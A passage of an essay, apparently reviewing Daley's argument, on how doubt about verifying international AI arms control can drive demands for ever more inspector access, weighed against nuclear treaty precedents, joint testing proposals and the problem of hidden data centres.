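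Better AI could speed up the loop. It would help inspectors find cheating, but it would also let them learn more from the same records, so the inspected state would restrict their access further. Better detection could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. This part of Daley's argument follows from Coe and Vaynman's theory that the access a state needs to verify compliance can also help it attack.

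However, each step in this loop can fail. Restricting inspectors need not leave much doubt if a narrow test answers the question, as the neutron detector did for Soviet missiles. Stronger proof does not always require inspectors to see more. A device that re-runs a larger random sample of the declared work is more likely to find a false entry, and the inspecting party still receives only one verdict. This would break the loop at its last step, if the devices work and both sides trust them.

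Governments can also respond to doubt by agreeing to less. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could detect without inspectors, but it let underground tests continue. In 1972 they limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Neither negotiation led to endless demands for access. The failed biological weapons protocol comes closer to that pattern, since limits on the proposed inspections added to doubts about whether they would work. But even those talks ended without an agreement, rather than in ever deeper inspections.

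The loop is therefore a real danger but not an inevitable one. Daley offers historical examples and a plausible mechanism, but no evidence of how often the loop has occurred, and he aims only to slow it down. He recommends that both countries test monitoring systems together before committing to a position, using methods of cheating agreed in advance. The testers would disclose who funds them, let others repeat their work and publish how uncertain the results are. A panel that both sides trust would handle the tests that might teach someone how to cheat.

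Joint testing has some precedent. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Joint tests can show how a detector performs, but a lower rate of false alarms would not satisfy people like Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control for other reasons.

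The loop, in which doubt leads to demands for more access, seems most likely to cause trouble over hidden data centres. Even a perfect check of every declared site can't rule out chips elsewhere, so opponents could always cite hidden sites as a reason for more access. But reading more code at the declared sites would expose more secrets without making a hidden site any easier to find. A government worried about hidden sites would learn more from tracking chips and visiting suspicious buildings.
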